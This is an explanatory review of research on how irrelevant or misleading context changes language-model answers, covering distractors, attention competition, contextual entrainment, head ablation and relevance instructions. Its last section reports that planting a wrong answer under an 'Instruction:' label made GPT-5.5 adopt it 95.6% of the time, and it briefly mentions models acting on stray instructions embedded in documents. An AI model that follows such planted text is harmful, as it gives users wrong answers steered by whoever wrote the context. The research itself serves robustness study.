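# Telling a model to ignore irrelevant context: what the instruction corrects and where it fails

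## Errors caused by context, and the one-sentence remedy

The prompt given to a large language model often contains more than the question, such as earlier messages, a web page fetched by a search tool, or a picture. Some of this material should not affect the answer but does, and a wrong answer that results is called a *context-induced error*. The easiest remedy is a *relevance instruction*, a sentence added to the prompt to tell the model which input to rely on or which to ignore. Researchers have tested such instructions on arithmetic, documents and images, with mixed results.

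Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, created a test set called GSM-IC by adding one irrelevant sentence to each of a set of school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Maria buys soap at $8 a bar, each bar lasts her two months, and the model has to work out how much she will spend on soap in a year. She needs six bars, which cost $48, and the model answered correctly. When the researchers added that Maria's neighbour buys a new shampoo and moisturizer every ten months, the model got the answer wrong, although it was still $48.

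Three styles of prompt produced three different wrong answers. With a prompt that demonstrated step-by-step reasoning, the model multiplied $8 by 12, as if Maria used up a bar a month, and answered $96. With a prompt that had it split the problem into smaller questions, the model answered $960 because it treated the neighbour's ten months as the interval between bars of soap. With a prompt that asked for a short Python program, the answer was $192, the price of 24 bars. Only the $960 calculation used a number from the extra sentence about the neighbour.

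The remedy was a line near the top of the prompt: "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." Shi and colleagues tested it over thousands of problems and found that it raised accuracy by up to about five percentage points. A companion sentence that just told the model to solve grade school math problems made no significant difference on its own. They do not show the problem about Maria's soap again with the line added, so that example illustrates only the error.

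Their models belonged to the GPT-3 family, and many newer ones are much harder to distract. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tests models by surrounding a short deduction with irrelevant rules. Most of the open-weight (freely downloadable) models stayed about as accurate with up to 32 such rules, and several made no errors at 128, though DeepSeek-R1 14B fell to 65% accuracy at 64. However, a small average loss can hide large losses on some questions. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 21,000 characters of made-up words in front of exam questions. On one benchmark, GPT-5.4 lost only 2.1 points of accuracy overall, but it lost an average of 26 points, after a correction for chance, on the 10% of questions where its accuracy fell most.

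### From prompt to answer

A model's answer depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set by training, and on its prompt, the input that the user and the surrounding software supply for a single request. Computing an answer from the two is called *inference*. A relevance instruction is a change at inference time, so it leaves the weights as they were. It takes only a few words, works on models whose weights the user can't change, and lasts only as long as it stays in the prompt.

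The model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of a probability, the *log-probability*, which is zero when the token is certain and becomes more negative as the token becomes less likely. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.3, their log-probabilities differ by about 0.69, as they would at 0.2 and 0.1. This difference between two candidate answers is the *decision margin*. Its sign shows which answer the model chooses, and its size shows how confident the model is in that choice.

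*Attention* is the part of the computation in which tokens influence one another. At each position, an attention head gives every available token a weight and combines information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. A typical model runs many heads in parallel. The weights within each head add up to one, so any weight given to an irrelevant sentence leaves less for the rest of the prompt.

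A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Typically, an image encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers in the format the model uses for word tokens. The patches and words then form a single sequence, so a photograph left over from an earlier turn enters the model the same way as one the question is about.

### Four kinds of troublesome context

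Most context is in the prompt for a reason, and much of it helps. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shows the range of effects context can have by measuring how different openings shift the logit of "Berlin" as the next word in "The capital of Germany is".

| Text before the question | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
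| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

This is a single example, but two of the rows are odd. The longer sentence about computers did almost as much harm as the false statement. The sentence about Paris helped, even though it contains no information on Germany, presumably because it shows what sort of answer fits. A model that interpreted "ignore irrelevant information" strictly would disregard that sentence.

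Four kinds of material cause errors. *Irrelevant facts*, such as the neighbour's shampoo, are statements that have no bearing on the correct answer. Any text or image that has no bearing on the answer is a *distractor*. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that as distractors resembled the question more closely, models became less accurate and spent more tokens on reasoning.

*Incidental images* are distractors too, which is easy to miss because the picture may match the topic. Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, had models rate how concrete a word is, from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), with various pictures alongside. People give the word "nature" an average of 2.92. The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL answered 3 beside a blank white image and 5 beside a photograph that a search had found for the word. The question was about the word, and even a fitting photograph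 of one scene does not make the word more concrete. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) traces how models that write out their reasoning come to use such visual cues as supporting evidence. The models mentioned the distractor much more often in wrong answers than in right ones.

*Misleading context* is relevant to the question but suggests a wrong answer, like the sentence about Munich. *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studied the visual version, in which the model has to answer from an image that comes with a false description.

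Finally, real documents often contain *text that looks like an instruction*, such as a leftover "Output as JSON" or an editor's note to revise a paragraph. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Helpfulness*, inserted such remarks into texts that the model had to translate, polish or otherwise process, and counted how often the model acted on them. The remarks are not malicious, unlike the commands that an attacker hides in a document in a prompt injection.

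A sentence that fixes one of these problems may do nothing for another, because the right reaction differs. The model should leave Maria's neighbour out of the calculation. The claim about Munich is relevant, so the model has to recognise it as false, or the prompt has to specify which source outranks it. An instruction to trust the image over the text would settle that for a false caption, but it could also keep the model from benefiting from accurate ones. If "Output as JSON" turns up in a document for translation, the model should translate it with everything else rather than obey it or leave it out.

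Instructions also differ in how much the model must work out. The GSM-IC instruction permits the model to ignore irrelevant information but leaves the model to find it. Jiang and colleagues warned that the image might be irrelevant and added "please base your rating solely on the word itself". This specifies which input to use, so the model has less to work out, but it also rules out the image in cases where it would have helped.

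### Measuring the harm

To tell whether irrelevant context caused an error, researchers usually compare the model's performance with the *no-context condition*, the same question with the distractor removed. They can compare *accuracy*, the share of questions the model answers correctly, across the two conditions. Some report the ratio of the two accuracies, called normalised accuracy. Shi and colleagues also report a stricter figure, macro accuracy, which counts a problem as correct only if the model answers every version of it correctly, whichever irrelevant sentence is added. They call their ordinary accuracy, which counts each version separately, micro accuracy.

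All of these can miss a change in individual answers. A *flip* is an item whose answer changes in either direction when the context is added, and the *flip rate* is the share of items that flip. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, inserted random encyclopedia text into yes-or-no questions about images. On one benchmark, the accuracy of the VLM LLaVA-1.5-7B rose by only 0.1 points, but 9% of its answers changed.

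In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) changed the labels of the answer options but added no distractor. GPT-4o got 39 of 50 questions right both before and after the change, yet eleven answers had changed: five from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. Four answers also changed when they repeated the original prompt unaltered. A flip rate should therefore be compared with a baseline from repeated runs of the same prompt, or ordinary variation between runs will be counted as an effect of the context.

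Ratings call for other measures, since a rating of 3 against a human average of 2.92 is not exactly wrong. The *signed error* is the model's rating minus the human one: +0.08 for "nature" beside the blank image, +2.08 beside the photograph. Its average over many words gives the direction of a bias, but errors of +1 and −1 cancel out. The *mean absolute error* (MAE) avoids this by dropping the signs before averaging. The *root mean square error* (RMSE) squares the errors first:

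RMSE = √( (1/n) · Σ (model rating − human rating)² )

where n is the number of words. Squaring makes large misses count for more. Errors of 0 and 2 have the same MAE as errors of 1 and 1, but an RMSE of 1.41 instead of 1.

### Two meanings of "calibration"

Papers on this subject use the word "calibration" for two different things that are easy to confuse. *Scale calibration* is agreement between a model's numerical ratings and human ratings on the same scale, which RMSE measures in the word-rating experiments. It is different from ranking the words in the right order. When Qwen2.5-VL rated how easily words call up a mental image, photographs improved the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.36 to 0.58, but the model's ratings became too high and the RMSE worsened from 1.39 to 1.78.

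*Output calibration* corrects the model's answer probabilities without using human ratings. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) observes that a prompt can favour one answer before the question is added. The method puts an empty input such as "N/A" in place of the question, records the resulting probabilities, and adjusts the model's outputs so that "N/A" favours no answer.

The empty input may not be neutral either. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a task where the model decides whether a sentence follows from a question. When "N/A" replaces both, the model leans towards "entailment", possibly because the two strings match. A correction based on that result would introduce a new bias.

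### What a good remedy has to do

A good fix restores the answer the model would give without context when the context hurts, and does no harm when the context helps or is absent. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (2023) sets much the same standard for systems that look up documents before they answer. One remedy it tests is a filter that uses a second model to discard passages that don't support the answer. The filter prevented the harm from irrelevant passages, but it also discarded relevant ones.

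Repairs inside the model have the same problem. Kukreja and colleagues replaced the outputs of attention heads in a model's middle layers with those from a run without the context. This recovered 41% to 90% of the support that the correct answer had lost to irrelevant text, but it also removed 45% to 87% of the support that the answer gained from text that stated it outright.

A test in which every caption is false or irrelevant would never reveal this harm, because a model that disregards all captions would look perfectly robust. Deng and colleagues therefore included accurate captions as well. *Over-correction* is harm that arises because an instruction makes the model discount helpful context. It could easily occur in the word ratings, where photographs raised Qwen2.5-VL's RMSE on the concreteness of abstract words from 0.77 to 1.07 but lowered it on concrete words from 1.14 to 0.82. An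 instruction to disregard the picture is unlikely to improve both of these *item subsets*, which are sets of test items that share a property.

The no-context answer may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues found questions that GPT-5.4 answered better with made-up words in front of them. A fix that always restored the no-context answer would remove those gains as well as the losses. That seems right, since made-up words are not evidence, but it means a successful fix could leave average accuracy unchanged.

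## How irrelevant context moves an answer

Accuracy and flip rates show that irrelevant text changes answers, but not how. Wang and colleagues inserted random encyclopedia text into questions about images and, to see how it changed the answers, looked at the probabilities behind them. The text fairly consistently made the models less confident and pushed them towards one of the two answers.

Their questions can be answered with "Yes" or "No", so the decision margin is

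m = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

A margin of 1.5 means that "Yes" is e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as likely as "No". The answer changes from "No" to "Yes" at a margin of zero, the *decision boundary*. Below, m_0 is the margin in the no-context condition and m_c is the margin for the same question with the added text.

### Competition for attention

Wang and colleagues' explanation starts with a single attention head. The head gives each token *i* a score s_i, and softmax turns the scores into weights by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the total. Let Z_O be the sum of exp(s_i) over the original tokens, those of the image and the question, and let Z_C be the same sum over the tokens of the added text. Without the added text, the original tokens receive all of the attention. With it, their share is

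λ = Z_O / (Z_O + Z_C)

This is always less than one, because an exponential is never zero.

The head then outputs a weighted average of the information from all the tokens. If the scores of the original tokens stay about the same, these tokens keep their proportions relative to one another, and together they contribute a share λ of the new average:

new output ≈ λ · (output from the original tokens) + (1 − λ) · (output from the added text)

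The rest of the network turns this output into an answer. If it does so in a roughly linear way, the margin is a mixture with the same proportions:

m_c ≈ λ · m_0 + (1 − λ) · m_text

Here m_text is the margin that the added text would produce by itself. Writing a for λ and b for (1 − λ) · m_text gives

m_c ≈ a · m_0 + b

This relation is *affine* (a multiplication followed by an addition), so its graph is a straight line. The slope a shrinks every margin towards zero, and the intercept b shifts every margin in the same direction.

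### A worked example

Wang and colleagues estimated a and b for the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, a benchmark of 8,910 questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. After each question they added a random Wikipedia sentence, introduced by "The following caption is possibly related to the image:". They used a filter to discard sentences that matched the picture. The best-fitting line through the margins had a slope of 0.55 and an intercept of −1.05. The paper's main text attributes these values to a more neutral introduction, but the appendix lists them under the "possibly related" wording and gives 0.71 and −1.24 for the neutral one.

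Suppose that the model answers "Yes" to a question with a margin of 1.5. With the sentence added, the margin becomes

0.55 × 1.5 − 1.05 ≈ −0.23

"Yes" is now only 0.8 times as likely as "No", so the answer flips. The new boundary is where m_c is zero, at m_0 = −b/a = 1.05/0.55 ≈ 1.91. Any "Yes" with an original margin below 1.91 should become a "No". A margin of 4 falls to 1.15, so the answer stays "Yes", although the odds in its favour drop from about 55 to 1 to about 3 to 1. Answers that were already "No" don't change.

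Without the shift, no answers would flip, because multiplying a margin by 0.55 can't change its sign. But the shrinkage makes the shift more harmful, because without it the boundary would move only to 1.05. Wang and colleagues compared the two effects on questions they had not used for fitting, this time with the neutral introduction. A line with both a slope and an intercept accounted for 92% of the variation in the new margins (R² = 0.92), compared with 76% for a shift alone and 64% for shrinkage alone.

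If this is right, flips should occur mainly among answers that were already close to the boundary. When Wang and colleagues divided the POPE questions into three groups by original margin, 42% of the answers flipped in the group with the smallest margins, 6% in the middle group and 0.1% in the group with the largest.

In these figures, an answer counts as flipped whenever the margin changes sign, which happened for 16.5% of the questions overall. When the researchers let the model write out its answer, only 2.3% of the answers flipped in the same condition. They report that the two methods agree on more than 90% of answers, but that is compatible with a large difference in the number of flips. The worked example probably overstates how often this model's written answers would change on POPE.

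### Other models, benchmarks and positions

The line also fit three other benchmarks and a second, smaller model reasonably well. The last column shows the margin "Yes" needed to remain the answer after the sentence was added.

| Model | Benchmark | a | b | R² | New boundary (−b/a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | POPE | 0.55 | −1.05 | 0.90 | 1.91 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | AMBER | 0.52 | −1.15 | 0.79 | 2.21 |
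| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MME | 0.54 | −1.08 | 0.83 | 2.00 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | GQA | 0.48 | −0.92 | 0.74 | 1.92 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | POPE | 0.56 | −1.58 | 0.86 | 2.82 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | AMBER | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.86 | 2.73 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | MME | 0.56 | −1.13 | 0.74 | 2.02 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | GQA | 0.62 | −1.55 | 0.78 | 2.50 |

The choice of sentences hardly mattered. When Wang and colleagues twice reassigned random sentences to the POPE questions, the slope and intercept for LLaVA barely changed. The fit was even better for another model, InternVL3-8B, with an R² of at least 0.87 on all four benchmarks.

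The line fitted worst where the added text did the most harm. For Qwen2-VL-7B on MME, a broad test of perception and reasoning, R² was only 0.42. The added sentence lowered the model's accuracy by 27.5 points and flipped 42% of its written answers. The share of "Yes" answers fell by 41.7 points, so nearly all of the flips were from "Yes" to "No".

Most combinations of model and benchmark drifted towards "No", though usually by much less. An exception was LLaVA on GQA, which answered "Yes" 9 points more often with the added text, even though its fitted intercept is negative. The direction also depends on the answer words. When LLaVA answered the POPE questions with "True" or "False", the intercept became positive (+1.12) and the share of "True" answers rose from 44% to 87%, but the slope was still well below one, at 0.51. The shrinkage therefore seems to be the more general effect, and the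 drift towards "No" can't be due only to weaker visual evidence for the object.

The same kind of sentence had a much smaller effect when it came before the question instead of after it. The slope was 0.73 and the intercept only −0.04, so the margin of 1.5 from the worked example would fall to about 1.05 and the answer would remain "Yes". Judged by the sign of the margin, 3.7% of LLaVA's answers on POPE flipped, compared with 16.5% when the sentence came last, and accuracy was 86% instead of 78%. For this model, moving the text before the question would prevent most of the flips without any instruction. The introductory wording also had an effect with no sentence after it.

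In more realistic tasks the results were less tidy:

- On multiple-choice questions, where the margin compares the correct option with the strongest wrong one, R² ranged from 0.73 to 0.94.
- With irrelevant text added to ordinary questions about photographs, it ranged from 0.58 to 0.92.
- With a conversation history that belonged to a different image, it ranged from 0.75 to 0.85.
- With irrelevant retrieved passages the fit was good (0.86 to 0.97), but there was little to explain, since no model lost more than 2 points of accuracy.

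Text that was about the image but contained errors gave much poorer fits, between 0.36 and 0.57. The straight line therefore describes distractors better than it describes misleading context.

### What the derivation does not prove

A good fit doesn't show that competition for attention causes the shift. Wang and colleagues did not report measurements of Z_O and Z_C, and they acknowledge that their derivation is not a complete causal explanation. It treats a network with many layers and heads as if it had one head, and it assumes that the added text doesn't change the scores of the original tokens and that everything after the head is roughly linear. Each question also has its own picture and random sentence, so each should have its own λ and m_text. A single line fits thousands of questions only if these values are similar for all of them, which the derivation doesn't guarantee.

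The evidence for the competition itself is better. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (2025) gives a mathematical argument that under softmax, the weight on each token shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/L as the number of tokens L grows. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured the effect in a small model they had trained to find the relevant document among as many as 10,000 in its prompt. In one layer, the relevant document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as they added documents, while the overall size of the output barely changed. Individual attention heads still ranked the right document first more often than the model named it, so some of the information was present but outweighed by the other documents.

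However, the largest prompts in that experiment contained about a million tokens, whereas Wang and colleagues added about 21 words. If competition alone explained the effect, longer sentences should also have shrunk the margins more, but they did not. Short, medium and long sentences placed before the question gave slopes of 0.70, 0.73 and 0.74.

The meaning of the text mattered more than its length. With the introduction and position held fixed, the slope on POPE was 0.63 for sentences that stated the correct answer, 0.55 for irrelevant ones and 0.37 for sentences that stated the wrong answer. The formula doesn't predict these differences, but it is consistent with them, because tokens with higher scores take more attention.

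To test whether the model simply adds the text's own lean towards "No" to its judgement of the image, Wang and colleagues measured the margin for the text with a blank image and subtracted it. The slope remained at about 0.55, so an added lean can't account for the shrinkage.

### Contextual entrainment

When a question has more than two possible answers, irrelevant text can also supply a wrong one. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that language models assign a higher probability to tokens that have already appeared in the prompt, even random words. They call this *contextual entrainment*. For example, Llama-3.1-8B correctly completes the prompt "Greece is located on the continent of". If "Japan is in Asia" comes first, the most probable continuation is "Asia".

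Researchers already knew that language models copy sequences. If a passage starts to repeat, the model predicts that it will go on as before. Entrainment differs because the words before the token don't have to recur. Entrainment is unlikely to explain the drift towards "No" in the image questions, since Wang and colleagues removed "yes" and "no" from their sentences.

Niu and colleagues tested five models with three kinds of context: a true statement of the same type as the question, a true statement of another type, and a single random word. The table gives the averages for Llama-3.1-8B. Softmax divides the exponentials of all logits by the same total, so the difference between two logits equals the difference between their log-probabilities. The last column is therefore the margin in log-probability between the correct answer and the word from the context.

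| Text before the question | Change in logit, correct answer | Change in logit, word from the context | Correct answer's lead, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact of the same type | +0.75 | +4.08 | 7.78 → 4.45 |
| Fact of another type | −1.23 | +4.92 | 13.63 → 7.49 |
| Random word | −1.17 | +4.01 | 13.50 → 8.33 |

A rise of 4 in a token's logit makes it about 55 times as likely relative to a token whose logit stays the same. A random word's average probability still rose only from 0.03% to 0.35%, because it started so low. Facts of the same type are riskier because they contain a plausible answer. On questions about the colour of a fruit's flesh, the correct colour's average lead started at only 2.4, and a fact about another fruit cut it to 1.0.

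The same facts also raised the logit of the correct answer, as the sentence about Paris did for "Berlin". Without such a fact, Llama-3.1-8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words like "love" and "football". Adding a sentence about Russian being spoken in Russia made "Spanish" more likely. False statements caused more entrainment than true ones, even when they were about a different subject from the question, such as "Japan is in Africa" before the question about Greece.

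### Switching off the responsible heads

Niu and colleagues then looked for the attention heads behind the effect. They attached an on/off switch to each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads and used training to find a small set whose removal would favour the correct answer over the word from the context. They found 36 such heads for questions about capital cities and between 30 and 110 for other types of question.

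In one test, the prompt falsely stated that the capital of Germany is Moscow, then asked for the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin" and "Moscow" were the second and fourth most likely continuations, but fell to 53rd and 68th with the 36 attention heads switched off. Across all the test questions about capitals, the distracting city had an average rank of 1,757 without context, 38 with it, and 1,290 with context but the heads switched off. Switching off the heads lowered scores on other tasks, such as translation and spelling correction, by at most about 3 points.

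This is good evidence that the heads contribute to entrainment, but weaker evidence that they cause wrong answers. The correct capital had an average rank of 1.00 in every condition, so there were no errors to correct on these questions. The set of heads is also not unique. Five repeated searches for the capital-city heads found between 60 and 96 of them, and any two sets shared only a third to a half of their combined members, though that is far more than chance would produce.

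Niu and colleagues concluded that the heads are specific to the task, because each type of question led to a different set. Two later papers found more overlap. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, searched on a mixture of 19 types of question, such as what colour something is or what it is part of. Of the 80 heads they selected, 75 were also selected in at least one search on a single type. Switching off the shared set reduced the distraction about as well as switching off a set tailored to the question, and did less harm to answers when the prompt had no distractor.

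Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested the effect on accuracy with whole sentences rather than single tokens. They switched off the 2% to 4% of attention heads that appeared in at least half of their searches on individual question types. This roughly halved the entrainment in six models. Average accuracy after an irrelevant fact rose from 60.7% to 64.5%, while accuracy without context fell 2.3 points from 77.5%. The shared heads account for some of the errors, but switching them off did not recover most of the accuracy lost to the irrelevant fact.

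### Larger models

In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how entrainment changes with model size. They tested seven Cerebras-GPT models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, by adding to the prompt either a random word or a false answer to the question, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich."

The false statement's effect shrank with model size, while the effect of a random word grew. The false statement raised the logit of its answer by 9.69 in the smallest model but only 2.30 in the largest. The random word's logit rose by 0.82 in the smallest and 1.97 in the largest. Both trends roughly follow a power law, in which a tenfold increase in size cuts the false statement's effect by about half and increases the random word's by about 65%. Six Pythia models showed the same two trends.

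Kukreja and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at ignoring false claims and worse at ignoring irrelevant tokens. A random word in the prompt gained more in the largest model than in the smallest, but it was further from overtaking the correct answer, because larger models give the correct answer a bigger lead to start with. Even with the random word in the prompt, the correct answer led it by 5.54 in the smallest model and by 8.24 in the largest.

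The models in that study are old and small by current standards, and newer ones give mixed results. Liu and Chu found that larger models in four more recent families had a slightly weaker tendency to repeat a sentence from the prompt. In Qwen3, a sentence expressing an opinion gained 3.91 in average log-probability per token in the smallest model and 3.35 in the largest. But for false factual statements the gain increased slightly with size, the opposite of what Kukreja and colleagues found for single tokens.

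Training also affected how much irrelevant context changed answers to factual questions. Liu and Chu compared three base models, which had only learned to predict text, with versions that had gone through *instruction tuning*, further training to follow requests. A true but irrelevant fact lowered the accuracy of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B from 79% to 45%. The instruction-tuned version's accuracy fell only from 79% to 73%, even without an instruction to ignore irrelevant context. On survey questions about opinions, however, instruction tuning made answers more stable in two model families and less stable in the third.

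## How an instruction changes behaviour while the weights stay fixed

A relevance instruction can affect the answer only through the same attention computation that processes the distractor, whereas instruction tuning changes the weights. Experiments show clearly that a few words about the context can change answers, but there is less evidence about how the model produces that change.

### From the instruction to the answer

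At every layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, called its *hidden state*, which attention updates with information from other tokens. In most language models, this information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the instruction can change the distractor's hidden states only if it comes before the distractor. If it comes afterwards, it can only affect how later tokens use those states.

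The score an attention head gives a token depends partly on the hidden state at the position attending to it. An instruction that changes this state can therefore lower a distractor's scores. If a distractor receives 40% of a head's attention, lowering all its scores by 2.5 would cut its share to about 5%, but no finite reduction would bring it to zero. The instruction could also leave the head's attention unchanged and change how later layers use the information.

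The wording of a request can redirect a model's attention. *Instruction-Aligned Visual Attention for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares how much attention image patches receive when the model is given a general request to describe the picture and when it is asked a specific question, such as which object is leftmost. The method treats patches as irrelevant if they receive a lot of attention under the general request but less under the question. However, neither prompt includes an instruction to ignore anything.

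Context can also reach the answer indirectly. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) traces how changing one word affects a vision-language model's verdict on safety. Blocking the last token from attending to the changed word preserved at least 92% of the difference in the verdict, but blocking it from attending to the text after that word, in the layers that mattered most, preserved only 18% to 51%. The later text had picked up the word's influence and passed it on. An instruction placed after a distractor is also later text, so it might pass on some of the distractor's influence as well as counteract it.

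*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests the effect of blocking attention to a distractor. Adding a blank image after a request made Qwen3-VL-8B refuse 36 percentage points more often, and blocking all later tokens from attending to the image removed 27 of those points. The other 9 can't come from the image's content, because no later token could attend to it. They may be due to the block itself or to the image tokens still shifting the positions of later tokens. An instruction still lets later tokens attend to the distractor, so it can reduce the distractor's influence, but only deleting the distractor removes it from the computation.

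### "Ignore the context" inside a model

The most direct evidence from inside a model comes from Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B so that it would reliably follow instructions to use or ignore the context. Each prompt contained a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", followed by an instruction and a question. The right answer was Paris if the instruction was "Ignore the context" and London if it was "Only listen to the context".

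Minder and colleagues then ran the same prompt with each instruction and copied the attention outputs at the last token from one run into the other. Copying them in layers 12 to 16, out of 32, was enough to switch the answer from London to Paris or back. These layers did not seem to supply the answer, because "London" became likely only after layer 24. The researchers interpret this to mean that the middle layers determine which source to use and later layers retrieve the answer from it.

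They also found a single direction in the hidden state at layer 16 that switches the model between its own knowledge and the context. They deleted the instruction from the prompt and set the value along this direction to −6 for the model's own knowledge or 6 for the context. The model then answered correctly in both settings for 83% of the statements, compared with 95% when it had the written instructions. The same direction worked in the ordinary instruction-tuned model, which had not had the extra training. That model answered correctly in both settings for 73% of the statements, far more than it did with the written instructions. The ordinary model apparently had a usable switch that the written instruction often failed to set.

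The experiment is good causal evidence that an instruction changes the hidden state and that this change alters the answer. But the context was false rather than irrelevant, and the model had to disregard all of it. With the GSM-IC instruction, the model must first work out which sentence to ignore, which the experiment didn't test.

The mechanism may partly apply to irrelevant context. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) derives similar directions by comparing prompts with and without context. On one set of questions with false context, the model gave the answer it had learned in training only 16% of the time. Steering it along a direction derived from false context raised this to 87%, and steering it along one derived from irrelevant context raised it to 74%.

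For images, the explanation is more speculative. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models take a shortcut by relying on a salient picture, and that an instruction to rate only the word discourages this. They attributed 0.2% of the influence on Qwen2.5-VL's rating of the word "nature" to the image when it was blank, and 8% to 10% when it was a photograph. However, these measurements compare different images, not prompts with and without the instruction.

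Models vary widely in how much a document still influences their answers after an instruction to rely on their own knowledge. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 100 factual questions, each with a one-sentence document that gave a wrong answer. When told to use only the document, all five models followed it every time. When warned that the document might contain errors and told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 12%, Llama 4 Maverick 51% and DeepSeek V3 71%. These percentages apparently leave out answers that matched neither source.

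The instruction worked better for facts the models were likely to know well. Claude followed the document on 12% of questions about obscure subjects and none about famous ones. Telling a model to rely on its own knowledge can't help much if it knows little about the subject.

### Prompting as inference about the task

Wang and colleagues offer a more abstract account, based on a 2021 paper by Xie and colleagues about how models learn a task from examples in the prompt. In that account, the model behaves as if it were inferring what kind of task or text it is dealing with. Wang and colleagues apply the idea to added text, which a model could interpret as a description of the picture or as something unrelated. The answer is then an average over the possible interpretations *z*:

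P(answer | input, text) = Σ P(answer | input, z) · P(z | input, text)

Each interpretation counts in proportion to how probable it is, given the prompt. Suppose a model would answer "Yes, there is a dog" with a probability of 0.8 if the text were unrelated to the picture, but only 0.3 if the text were a caption, because the text doesn't mention a dog. With a 10% weight on the caption interpretation, the probability of "Yes" is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. With a 70% weight, it falls to 0.45, and the answer becomes "No".

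On this view, calling the text "possibly related" gives more weight to the caption interpretation, and a relevance instruction should give it less. Neither wording has to change what the model would conclude under each interpretation. The text would still have some influence as long as the model gave the caption interpretation some weight, which it probably would if it had learned from images paired with matching text.

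Wang and colleagues offer this as a plausible explanation of their results. They did not observe the process or measure the weight given to each interpretation, and the account is flexible enough to fit many outcomes. It is useful mainly because it predicts that wording about the text's relevance should change the text's effect, even if the text stays the same.

### Calling irrelevant text "possibly related"

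The paper tests this prediction by introducing the same random encyclopedia sentences in two ways. One version calls the sentence a caption that is "possibly related to the image". The other is neutral, though the paper describes it as a neutral introduction in some places and as no introduction in others. The table shows the percentage of written answers that flipped relative to the no-context condition, first with the neutral version and then with "possibly related".

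| Model | MME | GQA | AMBER | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 9.0 → 9.8 | 7.6 → 14.3 | 6.3 → 5.7 | 2.3 → 2.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 20.5 → 33.4 | 16.0 → 15.6 | 7.2 → 12.3 | 3.3 → 3.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 4.3 → 42.0 | 3.9 → 30.0 | 2.9 → 19.7 | 2.6 → 11.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 7.8 → 7.9 | 8.0 → 9.4 | 5.6 → 6.0 | 4.8 → 4.1 |

Qwen2-VL-7B lost 27.5 points of accuracy on MME when the prompt called the text possibly related, but gained 0.2 points with the neutral version. The change in wording hardly affected InternVL3. The inference account doesn't explain why one model should be so much more sensitive than another.

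A control experiment raises a more serious problem for that account. Wang and colleagues tested LLaVA on POPE, inserting the introductions with no sentence after them. The figures below count how often the margin changed sign, not how often the written answers changed.

| Introduction | Flips with no sentence after it | Flips with a random sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 6.7% | 14.5% |
| "Possibly related" | 13.5% | 16.5% |

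The words "possibly related" had most of their effect even when no caption followed them. Perhaps introducing a caption and then omitting it is itself disruptive. Wang and colleagues ran this control only on LLaVA, so it is unclear how much of the 42% flip rate for Qwen2-VL-7B comes from the introduction alone. Tests of relevance instructions need the same control, with the instruction present but no distractor, because the instruction alone may change the answer.

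None of the introductions told the model that the text was *unrelated* to the image, so the experiment shows that suggesting relevance can do harm but doesn't test whether denying it would help. Any benefit would also depend on the model. With the neutral version, 20.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's answers on MME flipped, but only 4.3% of Qwen2-VL-7B's did, so an instruction could correct little in the larger model. For that model, it would be enough to avoid introducing the text as relevant.

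### Changing only the label

In *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Li and Liu (2026) give better evidence that wording can reduce the influence of context. For each of 500 multiple-choice questions, they picked a wrong option and put a statement such as "The answer is (B)" in the prompt, along with the text of that option. Only the label in front of the statement changed between versions of a question. They then counted how often the model gave the planted answer.

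| Model | Accuracy without the statement | Planted answer, no label | Planted answer, "Instruction:" | Planted answer, "Example:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 72.4% | 95.6% | 11.4% |
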